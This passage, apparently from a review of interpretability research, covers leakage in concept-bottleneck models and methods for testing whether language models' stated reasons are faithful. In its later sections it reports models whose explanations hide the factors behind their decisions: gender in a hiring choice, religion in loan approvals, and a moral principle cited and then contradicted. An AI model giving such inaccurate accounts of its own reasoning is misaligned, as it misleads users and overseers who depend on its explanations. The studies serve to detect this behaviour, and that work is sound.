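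Parisini and colleagues show that accuracy alone is not enough by comparing two models that both scored 100% on the concepts and on the final task. When they replaced every concept score with its true value, one model stayed at 100% on the task and the other fell to about 33%. Across eight experiments, these drops in accuracy had correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 with task leakage and 0.41 to 0.86 with interconcept leakage. However, a model with leakage may still keep its accuracy when its concept scores are replaced.

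Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the small gaps in the example. Parisini and colleagues treat models with rounded scores and independent training as free of leakage by definition. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage even with rounded scores, though less of it.

### Labels from vision-language models

Labeling every concept in every training example is expensive, so developers often use a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, in place of experts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested this on three sets of images that already had reference labels:

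- Shapes3d contains computer-generated objects with 42 concepts, and the task is to detect a red pill.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict a person's recorded gender from 39 other concepts, such as hair color.
- CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as the shape of the bill.

The first table gives the machine labels' precision (the share that are correct) and recall (the share of true labels found).

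| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three did badly on the simplest images. Colors and shapes are familiar concepts, so Debole and colleagues suspect that artificial scenes differ too much from the pictures the annotators learned from.

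They then trained bottleneck models on labels from each source, using the same concept list for all of them. To measure leakage, they ordered the concepts from least to most correlated with the outcome. They predicted the outcome from the first concept, then from the first two, and so on, once with the true values and once with the model's scores. Leakage is the average advantage of the scores, counting only positive differences, as a share of the largest advantage possible:

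$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\bigl(F_1^{\text{scores}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\, 0\bigr)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \bigl(1 - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)\bigr)}$$

Suppose the true values of three concepts give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model's scores for those concepts give 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The advantages add up to 0.6 out of a possible 1.0, so leakage is 0.6.

Each cell in the next table gives the F1 score for the final prediction, the AUC for the concepts, and the leakage. AUC is the probability that the model scores a concept higher for an example that has it than for one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

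| Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| CLIP scores, used directly | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| CLIP scores, imitated by another network | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
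| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

On CelebA, the model with labels from Grounding DINO predicted gender better than the one with expert labels, although its concept scores were much worse and its leakage was more than twice as high. A developer who checked only the final predictions would have chosen the Grounding DINO model, whose explanation could attribute a prediction to "gray hair" or "pale skin" when it was based on something else. Noisy labels would normally push the AUC toward 0.5, not far below it, so these AUC values are safer for comparing models than as absolute measures.

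Low leakage does not guarantee meaningful concept scores. On Shapes3d, the Grounding DINO model leaked little but could hardly detect the red pill. On CUB, one of the CLIP models had a concept AUC of 0.25 and leakage of 0.01, yet identified species almost as well as the model with expert labels. Leakage measures only the information in the scores that goes beyond the true concepts, and in CUB the true concepts already determine the species. A model's scores can therefore contain the information needed to identify species without matching the concepts they are named after, and its leakage will not rise.

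The three annotators date from 2024 or earlier, and Debole and colleagues did not test larger ones because of the computing power they required. Current models would probably label hair color and simple shapes much better, which should improve the concept scores. But better labels would not solve the whole problem, since even the model with expert labels had leakage of 0.41 on CelebA.

### The dispute over leakage

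Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage defeats the purpose of a concept bottleneck. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the rest of the body that these concepts do not cover. During training, the model may come to encode signs of the spread in its tumor-grade score. A clinician then cannot see the real reason for a recommendation, and correcting the grade can change the recommended treatment for reasons unrelated to grade.

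They advise developers to check first whether the true concepts can predict the outcome. If even a complex head fails and no more concept labels are available, they conclude that the data do not suit a concept-based model.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that banning leakage would make these models too inaccurate to use, because concept lists are incomplete in most real settings. The paper proposes "benign leakage", which keeps the extra information apart from the concepts. For leakage to be benign, the extra part must contain what the input reveals about the outcome beyond the listed concepts, and the information about each concept must stay in the part that an intervention changes.

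To encourage this, training adds the decision loss that the model would have if someone corrected every concept:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathcal{L}_Y\bigl(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\bigr)$$

Here g is the first part of the model, f is the head, and C := c means that all concepts take their true values. In the complaints example, an unnamed second score could record account size. The complexity score could then stay at 0.1 for every simple case, and correcting it would not erase the information about account size.

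Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photographs, using only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model used independent training and had no leakage. The other had 500 unnamed units alongside its 22 concept scores and was trained with the additional loss.

| | No leakage | 500 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The two heads also relied on similar concepts. For an average species, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free models that differed only in their random seeds. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0. Correcting concepts also made the model with unnamed units more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to call one model interpretable and the other not.

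The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because five large weights can match while hundreds of smaller ones decide many cases, and the gain of 26 percentage points comes largely from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts explain such decisions only in part, but argues that a leak-free model has the same limitation when the list is incomplete. This argument is hard to accept if the explanation has to describe the model rather than the bird, because the leak-free model's concept scores account for all its decisions, even though it is often wrong.

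A good response to corrections does not show that a model is free of leakage either. Parisini and colleagues found that, among models that represent each concept by a long list of numbers, those with more leakage can respond better to corrections. They also cite bird-classification experiments in which such models kept almost the same accuracy after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga does not dispute that leaked information may include shortcuts that fail on new data, but treats this as a problem of neural networks in general.

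If the extra information is mixed into the complexity score, the manager cannot separate it from complexity. Giving it its own channel means the score can still represent complexity, and the company can report how much of a decision the named concepts leave unexplained. Even that may not be enough for a lender, who could not name a reason for refusing credit if it came through unnamed units.

### Language models with built-in concepts

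*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies this separation to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the developer Guide Labs. As mentioned at the start, its output splits exactly into contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. With $\hat k$, $\hat u$ and ε for the named part, the unnamed part and the remainder of its internal state, the score of word y is

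$$\text{score}(y) = \hat k\cdot W_y \;+\; \hat u\cdot W_y \;+\; \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the list of output weights for that word. The named part draws on about 33,700 concepts and the unnamed part on about three times as many. Steerling-8B also learned to write by filling in masked words. Masking a word to measure its contribution therefore produces the kind of input the model met in training.

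The paper distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly predicts how changing an internal variable changes the output, and semantically faithful if the variable's name describes what it contains. If a variable named "sports" also carried information about gender, the sum would still give its exact contribution, but the name would be incomplete. Exact arithmetic does not prevent this leakage, which is a failure of semantic faithfulness.

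The developers used two safeguards against such mixing. Early in training, they often fed the labeled concepts forward in place of the model's own estimates, and they penalized overlap between the named and unnamed parts. The overlap still rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, as the model relied more on its own estimates and received more heavily masked text. A further training stage with a revised penalty reduced the overlap by 19%.

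The concept module makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. In reported comparisons of smaller models trained with and without the module, across a thousandfold range of computation, it worsened the curve relating performance to computation by a small, fixed amount. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in data and design, so the comparisons of smaller models are better evidence of the module's effect.

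The evidence on faithfulness is less complete. The named and unnamed parts together supply 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. Because this figure doesn't separate the two parts, it could be high even if the named part contributed almost nothing. A language model also rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept makes most likely, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. A "sports" variable that also encoded gender could still score well.

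The labels came from newer annotators than the ones Debole and colleagues tested. A language model from 2025 tagged 44 million passages, the developers grouped the tags into concepts, and a smaller classifier labeled the whole training corpus. On new passages, a language-model judge gave the classifier's labels an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. People who saw the words most typical of a concept rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. That study covered 34 concepts and tested whether the names fit the labeled texts, not whether they fit the model's internal variables.

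Strengthening a concept and reading the resulting text is a more direct test. After the main training run, roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength, a failure the developers associate with less frequent concepts. On scales from 0 to 2, the altered texts averaged 1.07 for presence of the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt instead gave 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. Further training that included such interventions raised the scores for altered texts to 1.25 and 1.06. The model had to learn to respond to changed concepts even though the contributions were already exact.

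The choice of concepts also limits what the explanations can cover. The library comes from general training text, and 38% of its concepts belong to science. If the library has no concept for an intent to leave, the effect of that intent would be spread over related concepts or fall into the unnamed part, where someone would again have to work out what each variable means.

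## Checking the abstract reasons a language model gives

A company can also ask a language model for its reasons, and the model will answer in concepts. Suppose the model marks complaints as urgent or not urgent and explains each decision. For one complaint it writes, "Urgent, because the customer is close to leaving." The manager has an explanation based on the customer's intent to leave, but no evidence that this intent affected the decision.

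Word scores cannot provide that evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that highlighted words come from the input, whereas a free-text explanation need not use any of the input's words. Words such as "eleven" and "competitors" can score highly for reasons other than an intent to leave, and the intent can affect the decision even if no single word scores highly. Testing whether a stated concept affects the decision therefore requires changing that concept.

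### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

An experiment in *Walk the Talk?* shows how a model's stated reasons can mislead. GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman in 74% of 100 runs. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and skills the same. GPT-3.5 now picked the other candidate, the 54-year-old woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

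The full method uses GPT-4o as the auxiliary model and has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the question's concepts, sorts them into broad categories and writes the edited versions, each with one concept removed or replaced.
2. The model under test answers every version 50 times, writing an explanation before each answer.
3. The researchers estimate each concept's causal effect (CE) from how far the answers shift, using the divergence measure described earlier.
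4. GPT-4o reads the explanations of the original question and records which concepts they present as influential. The share that cite a concept is its explanation-implied effect (EE).

The faithfulness of the explanations for question x is the correlation between the two lists of numbers:

$$F(x) = \text{corr}\bigl(\text{CE}(x),\, \text{EE}(x)\bigr)$$

It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects, and negative if they mostly cite those with small effects. Repeated runs are needed to show which reasons a language model usually gives because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses, it can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

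### Why the estimates are pooled

Sampling 50 answers per version limits precision and also makes effects look larger than they are. The divergence is never negative, so random variation pushes the simple estimate above zero even if the concept has no effect. With three possible answers and 50 runs of each version, the estimate then averages about 0.04. The estimate becomes infinite if an answer appears after the edit but not before it.

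*Walk the Talk?* therefore pools the questions in one hierarchical model, in which concepts in the same category share a typical effect size but not necessarily a direction. Suppose removing a concept changes the share of "urgent" answers from 50% to about 65%. On the log-odds scale used by logistic regression, that is a shift of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.4. If effects in this category typically have a size of σ, a simplified version of the pooled estimate is

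$$0.6 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 0.4^2}$$

The estimate shrinks to 0.12, a share of 53%, for a category whose concepts rarely matter (σ = 0.2), and to 0.48, a share of 62%, for one whose concepts often matter (σ = 0.8).

A second hierarchical model pools the correlations across questions, because a question may have only three concepts and a correlation based on three points is very unstable. The drawback is that the score for one question then depends partly on the other questions.

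Choosing the categories also means choosing a granularity. GPT-4o proposed 40 categories for one data set, and the researchers merged them into three because most had too few concepts to pool. Race and wealth then both counted as "identity", which meant assuming that their effects were similar in size.

### What the test found

The researchers tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on 30 questions from each of two data sets. One contains ambiguous questions about two people, written to reveal social bias, and the other contains medical licensing questions about a patient. The table gives the average faithfulness with 90% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right.

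| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking. On five of the social bias questions, the text determined the answer, for example by stating which of two people stayed in the car. All three models scored 0.95 on these questions, and high scores are expected there if the method works.

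The results for single questions are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. Each cell gives a concept's effect and the share of explanations that cited that concept.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
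|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 100% | 0.03 / 100% | 0.03 / 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 / 2% | 0.03 / 0% | 0.03 / 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 2% | 0.64 / 0% | 0.03 / 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models almost always answered "undetermined". When the rewrite removed any mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. They had explained their earlier answer by saying the question was ambiguous, but it was just as ambiguous without the wealth. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the models decline to choose when a question mentions social identity. When the rewrite swapped the men's wealth, making the man asking for help the rich one, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to call him incompetent.

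The example also shows that the score can be high or low even when no concept matters, because a correlation ignores the size of the effects. All three concepts had the same tiny effect on Claude after rounding, so its score of 0.45 depends on the pooling and on differences smaller than the rounding.

### How the list of concepts changes the verdict

*Walk the Talk?* acknowledges that a question has no single correct set of concepts. Yet the choice can reverse the result. Suppose the complaints model has these effects and citation rates:

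| Concept | Effect | Cited in |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to leave | 0.05 | 90% |
| Years as a customer | 0.40 | 0% |
| Complexity of the case | 0.15 | 50% |
| Product | 0.00 | 0% |

The correlation is −0.39 because the explanations usually cite intent, while the model mostly responds to the length of the relationship. If the auxiliary model merges the first two concepts into "the customer's relationship with the company", removing both has an effect of, say, 0.45. An explanation that mentions either one now counts as citing the merged concept, so the citation rate is 90% and the correlation rises to 0.97. The model and its explanations have not changed, but the merged concept hides the mismatch between them.

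Splitting the background into more details can also make a bad explanation look better. If one concept has all the effect and the explanations cite only a different one, the correlation among n concepts is −1/(n − 1). GPT-4o's answers about the bake sale nearly fit this pattern with three concepts, for which the formula gives −0.5. The published score is −0.34 because it pools these answers with those to the other questions. If GPT-4o had split the event into nine equally irrelevant details, the formula would give −0.1 for the resulting 11 concepts, even though the explanations would still omit the only concept that mattered.

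Concepts can also overlap. One question asks whether a Black man or a white woman was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o listed race and gender as separate concepts, but its edits for race also changed gender, so the researchers renamed that concept "social identities". When GPT-4o was the model being tested, gender alone had an effect of 0.51 and the combined concept had an effect of 1.24, and its explanations never cited either. The score therefore counts part of the same omission twice, and the effect of race alone remains unknown. The researchers manually checked 15 questions from each data set and found overlapping concepts in two from each. They also found errors in 6% of the sampled rewrites for the social bias task and 10% for the medical task.

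Whether an explanation passes also depends on the kind of effect it is compared with. *Walk the Talk?* measures direct effects, on the grounds that an explanation should mention what influenced the answer directly, whereas Toker and colleagues use total effects. If the complaints model responds only to a sharp tone, and customers write sharply because they intend to leave, an explanation that cites intent fails when compared with direct effects but can pass when compared with total effects.

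### When one edit is not enough

Concepts that usually occur together cause a different error. One medical question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, is "noted to be anorexic", denies being underweight and refuses hospital meals. All three models always cited the eating disorder when recommending a treatment, but removing it from the question had an effect of at most 0.04. The researchers suspect that the models could still infer the disorder from her refusal to eat and her view of her weight. The stated reason may therefore have been right even though the test counts it as unfaithful.

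Replacing a concept is less vulnerable to this problem than removing it, because the model can use the new value instead of the old one. But in the medical test, the researchers only removed concepts, since they could not easily judge whether a changed clinical value was plausible. This may account for some of that test's lower scores.

Omitting a concept with a large effect is stronger evidence of an unfaithful explanation than citing one with a small effect. In the same question, removing the statement that the patient was "alert and oriented" had an effect of 0.32 on Claude and changed its usual choice from cognitive-behavioral therapy to in-patient treatment. None of its explanations mentioned her mental state, while all of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Related details can make a concept's effect look small, but they do not account for the omission of a concept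 with a large effect.

As the researchers suggest, editing several concepts together would help with redundancy. In the complaint, one edit could remove the threat to cancel, the comparison with competitors and the question about notice periods. Someone still has to decide which details belong to the intent, and a broad edit may also remove the grievance that caused it.

### Removing shared concepts inside the model

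Another approach is to check whether the reasoning and the answer depend on the same internal concepts. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question directly, then again after writing out its reasoning. The researchers kept only cases where the two answers agreed.

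They used the same sparse autoencoder to break down the model's activations at the point of each answer, and treated the units active in both cases as shared concepts. They then subtracted those units from the activations behind the direct answer and measured the fall in its probability:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat y \mid r) - P\Bigl(\hat y \,\Big|\, r - \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i\Bigr)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the answer, r the activations, S the set of shared units, $a_i$ the strength of unit i and $d_i$ its direction. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, Δp is 0.60.

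The overlap between the two sets of active concepts was generally high, but it was a weak predictor of the size of the effect. A case with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, compared with 50% if overlap and effect were unrelated. The shared units did matter as a group, since removing them lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen active units.

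The effect varied widely by layer. It usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it differed by up to 0.3 between neighboring layers, so two researchers who each examined only one layer could reach opposite conclusions. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest value or the average across layers. The average seems safer for comparing models because the highest value reflects only each model's best layer.

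Some influential shared concepts never appeared in the written reasoning. This omission is not always serious, because a person may not recognize these concepts as reasons. For example, in a question about Chinese folk art, one shared concept was described as "formal academic or examination-style text". The method compares the model's internal state after the reasoning with its state when answering directly, so it doesn't check whether the written sentences are true. Another automated system names the concepts.

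### Tests on newer models

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models, most of them from 2025. A language model proposed concepts and wrote two versions of each application, one strengthening the concept and one weakening it. The researchers counted a concept as hidden if it changed decisions significantly in one direction but the model making the decisions cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

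Testing each concept on up to 2,500 applications could detect much smaller effects than running one question 50 times. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In hiring, five of the seven models had a hidden preference for women. Most hidden effects were between 2 and 6 points.

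The definition of a concept also affected the results. The hiring test included six versions of "gender", which differed in whether the edits changed pronouns, first names or explicit labels such as "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4, four versions counted as hidden influences and two as cited influences. A quality check removed 42% of all proposed concepts because their edits seemed to change something else too.

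The test counts a concept as cited even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics and, in the loan task, called them irrelevant. If the demographics did affect a decision, that statement would be false, but the test would not count their influence as hidden.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favorable conclusion by testing whether explanations help predict a model's other answers. They criticize tests that change one concept at a time, including the one in *Walk the Talk?*, for missing interactions between concepts. They also found that its editing method produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer data. Their own test uses pairs of real cases that differ in at most two features. Five language models predict the answer to the second case, with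 and without the explanation of the first, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, the score is 0.07/0.25 = 0.28. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

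These scores may overstate how much the explanations would help the manager, since in Hong and Roth's experiment language models gained much more from explanations than people did. The cases also came from tables with columns such as age and occupation, so the researchers could see exactly which features differed. Finding two complaints that differ only in the customer's intent would require a proxy for intent.

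*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests a model's explanation by editing the visual concepts the explanation cites. Editing two concepts instead of one does not always change the verdict. For four vision-language models, two of the test's scores changed by at most 0.05. Because the test edits only cited concepts, it can find false reasons but not missing ones.

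In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) started from unexpected behavior instead of a list of concepts. A language model read 30 responses to each prompt, picked out something odd, and tested possible causes with 5 to 15 edits. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. Each investigation cost about $1 to $2.

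The researchers then gave another language model three tools for reading the tested model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, and had it predict which edits would change the behavior. None of the tools improved its predictions. They usually detected both the relevant concept and the behavior but almost never showed that one caused the other.

The two studies disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its answers better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behavior and each other's, and each predicted the other's behavior as well as its own. Both results could be right, because the first study compared explanations and the second compared trained predictions. But the second gives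 the company little reason to trust a model's account of itself more than an outside test.

Some of the causes Karvonen and colleagues found depended on exact wording. One model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". An auxiliary model that listed the prompt's concepts might have included a desire for acceptance, which both versions express, but left out the word "hooked".
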